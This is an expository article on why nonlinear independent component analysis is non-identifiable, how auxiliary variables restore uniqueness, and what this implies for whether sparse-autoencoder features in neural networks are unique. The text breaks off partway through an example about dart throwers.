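# Non-identifiability of nonlinear independent component analysis and what it means for the uniqueness of sparse features in neural networks

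## Sources, mixtures and what it means for features to be unique

Independent component analysis (ICA) is a statistical method for recovering hidden signals from recordings that mix them. The usual example is the "cocktail-party problem", which *Independent Component Analysis* (Hyvärinen and Oja, 2000) uses to introduce the method. Two people are talking in a room with two microphones. Each microphone records a weighted sum of the two voices, with weights that depend on its distance from each person. The task is to recover the voices without knowing the weights. ICA relies on the voices being statistically independent and on one condition on the shape of their distributions.

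People who study the insides of neural networks face a similar problem. A network turns each input into a long list of numbers, and many researchers think these numbers are mixtures of more meaningful quantities, which they try to extract. In both cases, it matters whether the extraction has one right answer. A theorem shows that ICA has essentially one right answer for linear mixtures under certain conditions. This is far from true for arbitrary nonlinear mixtures, so whether a network's features are unique depends largely on which kind of mixture the network produces.

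### Independence and identifiability

A source, or latent variable, is a hidden quantity from which the observed data arise. Write z = (z₁, …, zₙ) for the sources and x for the observations. The mixing function is the map that takes z to x. In the linear case it is a matrix A, so that x = Az, and for the two microphones this reads

x₁ = a₁₁z₁ + a₁₂z₂
x₂ = a₂₁z₁ + a₂₂z₂.

If the analyst knew A, they could invert it to recover z from x. But they have only samples of x and must work out both A and z from them.

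Two sources are independent when the value of one gives no information about the value of the other. Their joint density is then the product of their individual densities: p(z₁, z₂) = p₁(z₁)p₂(z₂). Independence is a stronger condition than zero correlation. Hyvärinen and Oja give the example of a pair that takes the values (0, 1), (0, −1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0) with probability 1/4 each. The two values are uncorrelated, but if the first is 1, the second must be 0.

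*Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) gives the standard definition of a "right answer". A statistical model is a set of distributions P_θ, one for each value of a parameter θ. The model is identifiable if P_θ₁ = P_θ₂ implies θ₁ = θ₂. Different parameters then always produce different distributions, so unlimited data would determine the parameter. Identifiability is a property of the model, not of the method used to fit it. If two parameters produce the same distribution, neither a better algorithm nor more data can distinguish them.

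Their toy example is a simulated coin. The program draws a number from a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and prints heads if the number is zero or above. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ, so setting (μ, σ) to (1, 2) or (10, 20) gives identical coins that no number of tosses can distinguish. The model is therefore not identifiable, although the tosses do determine the ratio. In such cases, we can group the parameters into classes whose members differ only by a specified change, here multiplying μ and σ by the same positive number, and ask whether the data determine the class. This is called identifiability up to an equivalence class, and nearly every uniqueness result about hidden variables takes this form.

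Linear ICA also allows some harmless changes to the sources and A. Doubling z₁ and halving the first column of A leaves x the same. So does flipping the sign of both, or renumbering the sources and reordering the columns to match. These changes are harmless because they don't alter what each source represents. For example, a voice at twice the volume is still the same voice. By convention, every source has mean zero and variance one, which leaves only order and sign undetermined.

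Other equivalence classes are a much bigger problem. If a theorem determines z only up to an arbitrary invertible linear transformation, each recovered coordinate may be a mixture of all the true sources. A claim that z is identifiable is therefore of little use unless it specifies the equivalence class.

### Two sources and one unknown angle

If two independent sources are each uniform between −√3 and √3, they each have mean zero and variance one, and their samples fill a square when plotted against each other. Hyvärinen and Oja mix them with the matrix whose rows are (2, 3) and (2, 1), which turns the square into a parallelogram with edges parallel to the matrix's columns, (2, 2) and (3, 1). The mixtures x₁ and x₂ are not independent, because x₁ reaches its maximum only when both sources are at theirs, which fixes x₂.

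Much of the unmixing is routine. Since the sources are uncorrelated with unit variance, the covariance matrix of x is AAᵀ, which one can estimate from the data. A linear change of coordinates, called whitening, then makes the observations uncorrelated with unit variance too. The new mixing matrix Ã satisfies ÃÃᵀ = I, so it can only rotate or reflect. In the example, whitening turns the parallelogram into a tilted square. This leaves one unknown angle in place of the four unknown entries of A. With n sources, whitening reduces the number of unknowns from n² to n(n − 1)/2.

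Correlations can't supply the last angle, because rotating white data leaves it white. Everything now depends on the shape of the distribution.

Suppose the two sources are independent standard Gaussians. Their joint density is proportional to exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2), which depends only on the distance from the origin, so rotation leaves it unchanged. For any angle θ, the combinations z₁cos θ + z₂sin θ and −z₁sin θ + z₂cos θ are therefore also independent standard Gaussians. They fit the data perfectly and meet every assumption of the model, but each one mixes the two true sources unless θ is a multiple of 90°. Such a mixed decomposition is a spurious solution, and there are infinitely many of them here.

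With any other shape the tilt becomes visible. One way to see it uses kurtosis, which for a variable y with mean zero and variance one is E[y⁴] − 3. It is zero for a Gaussian, −6/5 for a uniform variable, and 3 for the sharply peaked Laplace distribution, a common model of sparse signals. For independent sources the kurtosis of a combination has a simple form:

kurt(z₁cos θ + z₂sin θ) = cos⁴θ · kurt(z₁) + sin⁴θ · kurt(z₂).

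For the two uniform sources this equals −1.2 at θ = 0, rises to −0.6 at 45 degrees, and falls back to −1.2 at 90 degrees. The kurtosis is most extreme exactly where the axis lines up with a source. By the central limit theorem, a sum of independent variables tends to look more Gaussian than its parts, so the least Gaussian directions are the unmixed ones. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (Forré, 2026) proves more generally that if at least one source has non-zero kurtosis, the directions of greatest absolute kurtosis are always single sources, up to sign.

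Kurtosis is convenient, but uniqueness doesn't depend on it. Forré's counterexample is a variable equal to 0 with probability 2/3 and to a or −a with probability 1/6 each. Its kurtosis is zero, but it isn't Gaussian. If every source had this distribution, the kurtosis would be the same at every angle, and the sources would still be identifiable.

The theorem that covers all these cases is usually named after Pierre Comon, although Darmois and Skitovich had proved the essential facts in the 1950s. Comon (1994), in *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?*, presented ICA as an extension of principal component analysis, which only removes correlations. Forré proves a version for centred data that can be written as both x = Az and x = A′z′, where both matrices are invertible, the sources in each description are independent and non-constant, and at most one source in z is Gaussian. Under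 these conditions, A′ is A with its columns reordered and rescaled, and z′ is z reordered and rescaled to match.

For two sources the proof is short. Hyvärinen and colleagues give an argument for any number of sources, and the two-source case of it goes as follows. After whitening, the rival sources u differ from z by a rotation (a reflection adds only a change of sign):

z₁ = u₁cos θ + u₂sin θ and z₂ = −u₁sin θ + u₂cos θ.

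Write ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ for the logarithms of the two source densities. The log density of u is then ℓ₁(z₁) + ℓ₂(z₂). If u₁ and u₂ are independent, this log density must also be a function of u₁ alone plus a function of u₂ alone, so its mixed second derivative vanishes everywhere:

sin θ cos θ · [ℓ₁″(z₁) − ℓ₂″(z₂)] = 0 for all z₁ and z₂.

This holds only if sin θ cos θ = 0 or the bracket is zero for every z₁ and z₂. In the first case, θ is a multiple of 90 degrees, and the rotation only swaps the sources or flips their signs. In the second, both second derivatives must equal the same constant, because z₁ and z₂ vary separately. Both log densities are then quadratic, which makes both sources Gaussian. So a genuine blend is possible only if both sources are Gaussian. One Gaussian source causes no ambiguity, but two Gaussian sources among a hundred can still rotate into each other. The argument needs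 smooth densities, so it does not cover the uniform example. Forré's proof uses Fourier transforms of the distributions and does cover it.

The argument assumes that the mixing function is a matrix. If the function can be any smooth invertible map, infinitely many different sets of independent sources fit the same data, whether or not the sources are Gaussian.

### Features, dictionaries and sparse autoencoders

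A neural network processes an input in stages called layers, and each layer computes a list of numbers. The list for one input at one layer is the activation vector y, which has M entries. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the presence of an elephant in a picture. A single entry of y often responds to several unrelated things instead of standing for one feature.

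The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that features correspond to directions instead of entries. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about large language models, gives the common wording, that high-level concepts are linear directions in the space of activations. Written out, the activation vector is approximately a weighted sum,

y ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_N d_N,

where dᵢ is the direction of feature i and zᵢ is how strongly the feature is present. There are stronger and weaker versions. According to *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) it is "not one hypothesis but a family".

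The set of directions d₁, …, d_N is called a dictionary. It usually has more directions than the space has dimensions (N > M). Storing more features than a layer has dimensions is called superposition. The directions cannot then all be perpendicular, so features interfere with one another. But a high-dimensional space has room for many nearly perpendicular directions, and the interference stays small if only a few features are active on any one input. "Sparse" means that most of the zᵢ are zero most of the time.

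To find the dictionary, researchers train a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that takes an activation vector y, computes from it a longer list of coefficients c(y), nearly all of them zero, and rebuilds the vector as

ŷ = Dc(y) + b.

The columns of D are the dictionary directions and b is a fixed offset. *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality* (2025) draws two assumptions from this formula: the linear representation hypothesis, from the weighted sum, and superposition, from the greater length of c(y). The formula makes a sparse autoencoder describe every activation vector as a sparse sum of directions, whether or not the network built it that way, so the autoencoder's output alone can't be evidence that the linear representation hypothesis is true.

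Hyvärinen and colleagues point out that dictionary learning is close to ICA. In its probabilistic form, it differs from linear ICA only in having more components than observed dimensions and in allowing noise. The extra components matter because Comon's theorem needs an invertible matrix, and a matrix with more columns than rows has no inverse. Even full knowledge of the dictionary therefore doesn't determine the coefficients. For example, given the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) in the plane, the vector (1, 1) can be written as the sum of the first two or as the third alone. Sparsity favours the third alone, and dictionary learning has to rely on sparsity to make such choices throughout.

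There is decent evidence that sparse codes are easier for people to interpret. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) collects results going back to the 1980s. In one of them, Murphy and colleagues (2012) replaced ordinary word vectors with sparse non-negative ones, and precision on a test of interpretability rose from 46 to 92 per cent. This is not direct evidence about uniqueness, since two quite different dictionaries might both be easy to interpret.

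### Three maps

To connect features with sources, Klindt and colleagues describe the situation with three maps. It is easy to run them together.

- **g**, from the latent variables z of the world to the input x. If z lists what is in a scene, g(z) is the picture of it.
- **f**, from the input x to the activation vector y. This is the network up to the chosen layer.
- **h = f∘g**, from the latent variables straight to the activations: first g, then f, so that y = h(z).

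The map g is surely nonlinear. If z₁ stands for an elephant and z₂ for a pink ball, then g(z₁ + z₂) is a picture of both objects, whereas g(z₁) + g(z₂), the two pictures added pixel by pixel, is a blur. The map f is also nonlinear, as it must be for the network to compute anything complicated. But h could still be linear, because f may undo the nonlinearity that g introduced. For example, squaring and taking the square root are both nonlinear, but squaring a positive number and then taking the square root returns the original number.

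The linear representation hypothesis is a claim about h. The comparison with ICA also concerns h, because someone who fits a dictionary to activation vectors observes y rather than x, which makes h the mixing function. The failure of uniqueness for nonlinear mixtures would therefore apply if h were nonlinear, but not merely because g is.

Klindt and colleagues acknowledge that it is controversial to assume the world has a definite set of latent variables. They offer a second reading, in which the features are the outputs of some function of the input, and h maps those features to the activations. Under both readings, the question is whether h is linear.

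In a direct check, Klindt and colleagues gave a vision network, ViT-B/16, a generated image of an elephant, one of a pink ball, and one of both together, then compared the sum of the first two activation vectors with the third. They did the same with photographs of a dog, a cat, and the two side by side. Over ten such examples, the sum pointed in nearly the same direction as the vector for the joint image. The two were significantly more similar than the two single-image vectors were to each other (p < 10⁻⁵). There was no such effect with raw pixels (p ≈ 0.88). In their illustration, subtraction works similarly, with "pink ball" minus "ball" plus "elephant" landing close to "pink elephant".

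This is suggestive but falls well short of establishing linearity. A linear map must satisfy h(z₁ + z₂) = h(z₁) + h(z₂) for all latent vectors, and the test covers only ten pairs in one network. Cosine similarity, the measure of agreement, also ignores length, so a network that averaged the two vectors would score the same as one that added them.

The same authors argue on theoretical grounds that training for classification makes h linear. Their argument assumes that h is invertible, which is hard to reconcile with their premise that the world has far more latent variables than the layer has dimensions. Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, give a more precise condition. Suppose the correct labels depend on z only through r independent linear combinations of its entries. If the layer has at least r dimensions, then at the optimum of training h is linear in z, apart from a component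 that doesn't affect the predicted labels. If the layer has fewer than r dimensions, the optimal h is generically nonlinear. In simulations with r = 8, they varied the layer's width from 2 to 10. Nonlinear encoders outperformed linear ones at widths below 8, and both came close to a perfect fit at widths of 8 or more.

Superposition is therefore compatible with a linear h only when the task depends on the many features through a small enough number of combinations. It is not obvious whether this holds for a large language model, and we cannot assume that it does.

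Suppose h is linear, so that h(z) = Az with z sparse. Then every activation vector is a sparse sum of the columns of A. A theorem about sparse sums can show that A and z are the only solution up to order and scale, if the theorem's other conditions hold. Now suppose h is nonlinear. A sparse autoencoder trained on the same activations still produces a dictionary and a sparse code for each input, because its formula allows no other kind of output. But the true z may no longer be the coefficients of any such sum, so we can no longer assume the theorem's premise. How much of the claim that sparse features are unique still holds when h is nonlinear?

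## Why a general nonlinear mixture has infinitely many independent decompositions

Suppose the observations are x = f(z), where the sources z are independent and the mixing function f may be any smooth invertible map. To recover the sources, an analyst looks for an unmixing function g that makes the entries of g(x) independent. For linear mixtures of non-Gaussian sources, Comon's theorem guarantees that there is essentially one such function. In *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* (1998; usually cited as the 1999 journal version), Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed that there are always infinitely many if the mixing function is unrestricted, and explained how to construct families of them.

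Some decompositions differ only in ways that don't matter. If z₁ and z₂ are independent, then so are z₁³ and exp(z₂), so independence alone can't determine the scale on which to measure a source. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (Gresele, von Kügelgen et al., 2021) therefore treats two decompositions as equivalent if they differ only by the order of the sources and by an invertible function applied to each source separately. This is the nonlinear counterpart of "up to order and scale" in linear ICA. Infinitely many non-equivalent decompositions remain, and the proof takes three steps.

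### Darmois's construction

The first step is to show that at least one independent decomposition exists for any data. Hyvärinen and colleagues credit the construction to Darmois, who published it in 1952.

The heights and weights of a large group of adults give a simple example. For each person, let u₁ be the fraction of the group who are shorter, and let u₂ be the fraction of people of exactly the same height who weigh less. Height and weight are correlated, but u₁ and u₂ are independent. One tenth of tall people have u₂ above 0.9, and so do one tenth of short people, because u₂ compares each person only with others of the same height.

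In general, for two observed variables X₁ and X₂ with a joint density, the construction is

u₁ = P(X₁ ≤ x₁)
u₂ = P(X₂ ≤ x₂ | X₁ = x₁).

The proof relies on a standard fact. If a continuous variable X has the cumulative distribution function F(x) = P(X ≤ x), and F is strictly increasing, then F(X) is uniform between 0 and 1, because for any a in that range

P(F(X) ≤ a) = P(X ≤ F⁻¹(a)) = F(F⁻¹(a)) = a.

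So u₁ is uniform. Among data points with the same value of x₁, u₂ is the conditional distribution function of x₂ applied to x₂, so it is uniform as well. Since u₂ has the same distribution for every value of x₁, it is independent of x₁ and therefore of u₁.

The same result follows from the densities. The map from x to u scales small areas by the factor p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁), which is the joint density p(x₁, x₂). Dividing the density of the data by this factor gives 1 everywhere on the unit square, which is the density of two independent uniform variables.

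The map is also invertible wherever the density is positive, because u₁ determines x₁, and x₁ and u₂ together determine x₂. Its inverse is therefore a possible mixing function that produces exactly the observed data from independent sources. With more variables, each uᵢ is likewise the conditional distribution function of xᵢ given all the earlier variables.

The recipe doesn't refer to the true sources. As Gresele and colleagues point out, it gives independent components even for data that never came from independent sources. It also always returns the first observed variable, on a new scale, as one of the "sources". Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2019) call this absurd in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, because any observed variable could count as an independent component if independence were the only criterion. The starting variable can also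 be one computed from the observed variables. If an analyst started from each person's body mass index, the recipe would return the person's rank by body mass index as one of the two hidden "sources".

### A linear mixture with a nonlinear wrong answer

The result can be far from the truth, as in the following example. Let z₁ and z₂ be independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and suppose the analyst observes z₁ and the sum t = z₁ + z₂.

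If the analyst starts from z₁, the construction correctly recovers z₁ and z₂. Since z₁ is already uniform, u₁ = z₁. Given z₁, the total t is uniform between z₁ and z₁ + 1, so u₂ = t − z₁ = z₂.

Starting from t gives something else. The density of t rises in a straight line from 0 at t = 0 to 1 at t = 1, then falls back to 0 at t = 2. Given t, the source z₁ is uniform over the values it can still take. These run from 0 to t if t is at most 1, and from t − 1 to 1 if t is larger. The construction therefore gives

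for t ≤ 1: u₁ = t²/2 and u₂ = z₁/t
for t > 1: u₁ = 1 − (2 − t)²/2 and u₂ = (z₁ − t + 1)/(2 − t).

For example, the sources (0.2, 0.6) sum to 0.8 and become (0.32, 0.25), and the sources (0.9, 0.6) sum to 1.5 and become (0.875, 0.8).

One can check independence at a single point. The component u₁ is at most 1/2 exactly when t ≤ 1, that is, in a triangle covering half of the square of possible sources. Within this triangle, u₂ is at most 1/2 when z₁ ≤ z₂, which is half of the triangle. The probability of both is therefore 1/4, as independence requires. The full check uses partial derivatives. For t ≤ 1, the derivatives of u₁ with respect to z₁ and z₂ are both t, and those of u₂ are z₂/t² and −z₁/t². The determinant is −(z₁ + z₂)/t = −1, and it is also −1 for t > 1. The map from z to u therefore preserves area, so u is uniform on the square, like z.

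But u₁ and u₂ are not the sources, and each is about as close to one source as to the other. Since u₁ depends only on the total, (0.2, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.2) have the same u₁. When the total is at most 1, u₂ is the share of the total that comes from z₁, so (0.2, 0.6) and (0.1, 0.3) have the same u₂. Integrating over the square gives a correlation of 0.7 between u₁ and each source. The correlation of u₂ is 2/3 with z₁ and −2/3 with z₂.

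This mixture is linear and its sources are not Gaussian, so by the theorem Forré proves, linear ICA would recover z₁ and z₂ up to order and scale. It never returns the wrong answer above because t²/2 and z₁/t are not linear functions of the observations. The solution is therefore unique only because the analyst is restricted to linear unmixing functions. If nonlinear ones are allowed, the solution is not unique, even though the true mixture is linear.

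### Turning a disc inside the square

We now have two inequivalent decompositions of the same data. The second step of the proof uses measure-preserving maps to turn one decomposition into infinitely many. These maps move points in the space of sources but leave the sources' joint distribution unchanged.

Suppose a is such a map, and write z′ = a(z). Then z′ has the same distribution as z, so its entries are independent too. The observations are

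x = f(z) = f(a⁻¹(z′)).

The mixing function f with sources z therefore produces the same distribution of observations as f∘a⁻¹ with sources z′. If a mixes the coordinates, z′ is a spurious solution. *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf, 2022) attributes both this construction and the use of Darmois's construction to Hyvärinen and Pajunen.

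For two uniform sources, a map of the square to itself preserves the distribution if it preserves area. An ordinary rotation doesn't qualify because it moves the corners outside the square, but a nonlinear map can avoid this by rotating only the middle.

Draw a disc with centre (0.5, 0.5) and radius R = 0.4, and leave every point outside it where it is. Turn each point inside it about the centre by an angle that depends on its distance r from the centre:

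φ(r) = θ(1 − r²/R²)².

The angle is θ at the centre and falls smoothly to zero at the edge. Replacing the square with a higher power gives as many continuous derivatives as needed. The map preserves area because each thin ring of the disc turns about the centre without stretching, so points spread evenly over the ring stay evenly spread. In polar coordinates, the map takes (r, α) to (r, α + φ(r)). Its Jacobian determinant is 1 and r doesn't change, so the area element r dr dα stays the same.

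With θ = 160°, the map does the following to five points that share the same value of the second source:

| Original point | Distance from centre | Angle | New point |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 160° | (0.5, 0.5) |
| (0.6, 0.5) | 0.1 | 140.6° | (0.423, 0.563) |
| (0.7, 0.5) | 0.2 | 90° | (0.5, 0.7) |
| (0.8, 0.5) | 0.3 | 30.6° | (0.758, 0.653) |
| (0.9, 0.5) | 0.4 | 0° | (0.9, 0.5) |

Only the first source varies down the table, but both new coordinates vary because each one mixes both sources inside the disc. The new coordinates are still independent and uniform over the whole square, and the edges and corners, which made the rotation detectable in the linear case, haven't moved.

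We still need to check that the disc map isn't one of the harmless changes, which apply a separate function to each coordinate, perhaps after swapping them. The disc map fixes every point in a strip along the bottom edge of the square. A harmless change that does the same can't swap the coordinates, because that would move points in the strip. It must also leave the first coordinate unchanged everywhere, because the strip contains every possible value of that coordinate. The same argument for the strip along the left edge shows that the second coordinate must be unchanged too. The only harmless change that fixes both strips is therefore the identity, and the disc map isn't the identity because it moves some points.

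The same argument shows that different values of θ give spurious solutions that are not equivalent. Applying the map with angle θ₁ and then undoing the map with angle θ₂ gives the disc map with angle θ₁ − θ₂, which again moves points unless the two angles are equal. One could also get more solutions by varying the disc's radius or centre, or by turning several discs at once.

Other source distributions have measure-preserving maps of their own. Gresele and colleagues describe one that reintroduces the rotation problem for Gaussian sources. It reshapes each source separately into a standard Gaussian, rotates the pair, which leaves its distribution unchanged, and then undoes the reshaping. For uniform sources and a rotation of 45°, the point (0.2, 0.6) becomes (−0.84, 0.25), then (−0.77, −0.42), and finally about (0.22, 0.34). Nonlinear functions can turn any continuous sources into Gaussian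 ones, so excluding Gaussian sources, as Comon's theorem does, no longer rules out these rotations.

### Giving the components any distribution

The third step of the proof shows that it doesn't help either if the analyst knows more about the sources than their independence, for instance that each source has a sharply peaked distribution.

If u is uniform between 0 and 1, and H is the distribution function of the distribution we want, then H⁻¹(u) has that distribution. This reverses the standard fact used in the first step. For a Laplace distribution with mean zero and scale one, H⁻¹(u) is ln(2u) when u is below 1/2 and −ln(2(1 − u)) when it is above. The wrong answer (0.32, 0.25) from the example with the total then becomes roughly (−0.45, −0.69). Applying H⁻¹ to both components of every data point turns the wrong components into independent Laplace variables. Hyvärinen and colleagues note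 in their 2023 review that one can reproduce the distributions of the original components exactly without recovering the components themselves.

Looking for the least Gaussian components, as in linear ICA, therefore does not identify the true ones. The analyst can reshape each component's distribution after mixing, so any set of wrong components can be made as non-Gaussian as the true ones. Even knowing each source's exact distribution would not narrow down the choice.

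Together, the three steps prove the theorem. Darmois's construction gives one set of independent components for any data with a suitable density. Measure-preserving maps turn that set into infinitely many, no two of which are equivalent. Reshaping each component separately then gives every set whatever distributions the analyst expects.

The proof makes two assumptions. First, it treats the observations as independent draws from one distribution. *Publications*, the list of papers on Hyvärinen's website, describes the solution in his 1999 paper as highly non-unique "if the data has no temporal structure". An observed auxiliary variable, such as time, can make the sources identifiable again. Second, the proof allows any smooth invertible mixing function. A linear mixture has the same matrix everywhere, so data from one region constrains the answer in all the others. An arbitrary nonlinear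 mixture has no such link between regions, so the disc can turn while the rest of the square stays still.

### The machine-learning version

The theorem attracted renewed attention in machine learning because of work on "disentanglement", which aims to learn representations in which each coordinate stands for one property of the data, such as the colour or position of an object in an image. Much of this work uses variational autoencoders, in which one network turns an image into a short list of latent numbers and a second rebuilds the image from them. Training also pushes the latent numbers towards independent Gaussians, and many researchers hoped that a stronger push towards independence would be enough to separate the properties.

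Locatello, Bauer, Lucic and colleagues (2019) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that independence is not enough to identify the sources in general. For any two or more independent sources with a density, infinitely many invertible maps of the source space to itself leave the joint distribution unchanged while making every output depend on every input almost everywhere. These maps mix the sources more thoroughly than the map in the disc example, which leaves points outside the disc where they are. The Gaussian rotation above also makes every output depend on every input, provided that no entry of the rotation matrix is zero. An algorithm that sees only the images cannot tell the original sources from the mixed ones, so a representation that separates one set must mix the other.

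Hyvärinen and colleagues regard the theorem as a slight variation on Darmois's construction. The 2019 paper's larger contribution was an experiment in which Locatello and his co-authors trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets. They compared six methods based on variational autoencoders, each with six settings of its main parameter and 50 random seeds (numbers that fix the random choices in training). The methods did not use the images' labels, which recorded the properties that generated each image, but the researchers could use them to score how well each model had separated those properties.

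The random seed and parameter settings mattered more than the method. A model trained with poor settings could beat one trained with good settings if it had a better seed. The study found no reliable way to identify the well-disentangled models without labels. It also found no clear evidence that disentangled representations helped models learn later tasks from fewer examples, which had been one of the main reasons for wanting them.

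We would expect results to vary between seeds if many different solutions fit the data equally well, but the variation doesn't prove that this is the cause, because runs can also differ when training stops at a poor solution. The failure to select good models without labels is closer to what the theorem predicts, since a wrong decomposition can match the data and the assumed source distribution perfectly.

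Since then, researchers have mostly responded by changing the assumptions. In 2020, Locatello and several co-authors used pairs of images that share some of their properties, which gives the learner information that single images lack. Others have used auxiliary variables, or looked for classes of mixing functions that are broader than the linear ones but still exclude Darmois's solutions. These results are consistent with the theorem because each drops something it assumes.

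### The functions a trained network prefers

The theorem treats all smooth invertible functions alike, but a network's architecture and training procedure make some functions much easier to learn than others. One might therefore object that an impossibility result about all such functions is weak evidence about the one a network actually learns.

Gresele and colleagues argue that the standard spurious solutions are "non-generic", meaning that they need a special arrangement we wouldn't expect in nature. In Darmois's solution, the first observation depends on only one of the supposed sources, the second on two, and so on. Two microphones in a room would rarely record voices in this way. In the solution that rotates Gaussians, the mixing function depends on the exact distributions of the sources, whereas a room's acoustics don't depend on what people are saying.

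A preference among solutions can also be enough on its own to single one out. In *Minimal Nonlinear Distortion Principle for Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, Zhang and Chan propose choosing the solution whose mixing function is closest to linear. They penalise the mean squared difference between the mixing function and its best linear fit. In the example with the total, this penalty is zero for the true sources and positive for u₁ and u₂, so it selects the correct solution.

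However, spurious solutions can be simple enough that a sensible method would not avoid them. In the same example, the mixing function that produces the data from the wrong components is nearly linear. The best linear fit from u₁ and u₂ accounts for 98 per cent of the variance of t and 93 per cent of the variance of z₁. The wrong components are roughly the right ones rotated by 45° and gently bent. When the data are noisy, a general preference for simple functions might not be enough to separate the two solutions. In the disc example, spurious solutions can be arbitrarily close to the true one, because the solution moves away from it continuously as θ grows from zero.

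Some preferences that sound reasonable rule out much less than one would hope. Gresele and colleagues examine a criterion from research on cause and effect, which requires that the mixing function not systematically stretch space the most where the sources are densest. If the sources are uniform, their density is the same everywhere and the criterion holds automatically. Darmois's construction always produces uniform components, so the criterion can't exclude it. Buchholz and colleagues prove a similar negative result for mixing functions that preserve volume. The disc example shows why this happens with uniform sources, since if f preserves volume, so does f followed or preceded by a rotation of this kind.

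The best evidence for the objection comes from several studies, cited by Buchholz and colleagues, in which training itself tended to lead variational autoencoders to functions with nearly orthogonal derivatives. This means that small changes to two different latent numbers move the output in nearly perpendicular directions. Buchholz and colleagues also report that this tendency helps with disentanglement in practice, which may explain why these models often find meaningful properties despite the theorem.

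But such a tendency only helps if the true mixing function has the same property. In the example with the total, changing z₁ moves the observations in the direction (1, 1) and changing z₂ moves them in the direction (0, 1). These directions are 45° apart, so a tendency toward perpendicular directions would make the true sources harder to recover. The six methods in the 2019 experiment were all variational autoencoders, and whatever tendencies they had did not reliably produce good results across seeds.

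Perfect agreement between training runs would establish statistical identifiability, but structural identifiability requires that the components are the variables that actually generated the data. For example, "always apply Darmois's construction starting from t" is a very strong preference, but it gives the same wrong components every time. To establish structural identifiability, one needs to specify the preference, prove that it leaves only one answer, and have some reason to believe that the true mixing function satisfies it.

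## How an observed auxiliary variable restores uniqueness

The disc map from the previous example is a spurious solution because it preserves the uniform distribution. Now suppose the data come in two batches with the same mixing function but different source distributions. In the first batch, both sources are uniform between 0 and 1, as before. In the second, z₂ is still uniform but z₁ has the density 2z₁, so large values are more common.

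In the first batch, the disc map with θ = 160° still gives two independent uniform variables, but in the second batch the new variables are not independent. The map preserves area and moves the point (0.7, 0.5) to (0.5, 0.7), so the new point has the old point's density, 2 × 0.7 = 1.4. Nothing outside the disc has moved, so the new coordinates can be independent only if their density is twice the first coordinate everywhere, which would make it 1.0 at (0.5, 0.7). An analyst who knows which batch each observation came from can therefore reject this solution.

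The batch label is an auxiliary variable, an extra observed quantity on which the distribution of the sources depends. It is usually written u, and from here on u no longer refers to the components of Darmois's construction. For any single value of u, infinitely many independent decompositions still exist, and the analyst could apply Darmois's construction to each batch separately. But this would generally give a different unmixing function for each batch, and a spurious solution now has to keep its components independent for every value of u with the same function.

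### The theorem and its variability condition

The general result comes from the 2019 paper on auxiliary variables by Hyvärinen and colleagues. Write qᵢ(zᵢ, u) for the logarithm of the density of source i when the auxiliary variable has the value u. The model assumes

log p(z | u) = q₁(z₁, u) + … + qₙ(zₙ, u).

The sources are conditionally independent given the auxiliary variable u, meaning that they are independent among observations with the same value of u. They may be dependent in the data as a whole, for instance if u raises or lowers all of them together. The mixing function can be any smooth invertible map from n sources to n observed variables.

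The theorem also needs u to affect the sources in sufficiently varied ways. For each value of u and each point z, collect the slopes and curvatures of the log densities in one list of 2n numbers:

w(z, u) = (q₁′, …, qₙ′, q₁″, …, qₙ″),

where the primes denote derivatives with respect to the source. The variability condition requires that at every point there are 2n + 1 values u₀, u₁, …, u₂ₙ for which the 2n differences w(z, uⱼ) − w(z, u₀) are linearly independent. Two sources need at least five values of u, and a hundred sources need at least 201. If the condition holds, the data determine the sources up to order and an invertible function of each one.

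The proof extends the argument that settled the linear case with two sources. Let z′ be a rival set of sources and let v be the map that takes it to the true set, so z = v(z′). The log density of z′ given u is

q₁(v₁(z′), u) + … + qₙ(vₙ(z′), u) + log |det J(z′)|,

where J is the Jacobian of v, the matrix of its partial derivatives. Subtract the same expression for the reference value u₀. The Jacobian term cancels because v doesn't depend on u. Write Δqᵢ for the change in qᵢ between u₀ and u. If the rival sources are also conditionally independent, the remaining sum must split into separate functions of z′₁, …, z′ₙ, and its mixed derivative with respect to any two of them, z′ⱼ and z′ₖ, must be zero:

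Σᵢ [Δqᵢ″ · (∂vᵢ/∂z′ⱼ)(∂vᵢ/∂z′ₖ) + Δqᵢ′ · ∂²vᵢ/∂z′ⱼ∂z′ₖ] = 0.

At a given point, this is one linear equation in 2n unknowns: n products of first derivatives and n mixed second derivatives. Each additional value of u gives another equation in the same unknowns. With 2n linearly independent equations, all the unknowns must be zero.

In particular, the product of any two different entries in a row of J is zero, so each row has at most one non-zero entry. Since v is invertible, each row must have exactly one, and no two rows can share a column. The non-zero entries also can't change columns between points, because J would have to be singular somewhere in between. Each true source is therefore a function of a single rival source, which is the harmless kind of change.

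Hyvärinen and colleagues turn this into a method by training a classifier to distinguish real pairs (x, u) from pairs in which u is random. The classifier must have the form Σᵢ ψᵢ(hᵢ(x), u), which treats each learned feature hᵢ separately. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, its output converges to log p(x | u) − log p(x), and the features hᵢ match the sources up to order and reshaping. The theorem assumes that the learned map is invertible, but the method worked reasonably well in their simulations without enforcing this.

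### When the auxiliary variable changes too little

Observing many values of u does not restore uniqueness if they all change the sources in the same way. Suppose several people throw darts at a board, and u identifies the thrower. Each person's horizontal and vertical errors are independent Gaussians with mean zero and equal spread, but the spread differs between people. For each thrower, a dart's distance from the centre is then independent of its direction. So (horizontal error, vertical error) and (distance, direction) are rival pairs of sources, and both pairs are independent given u.

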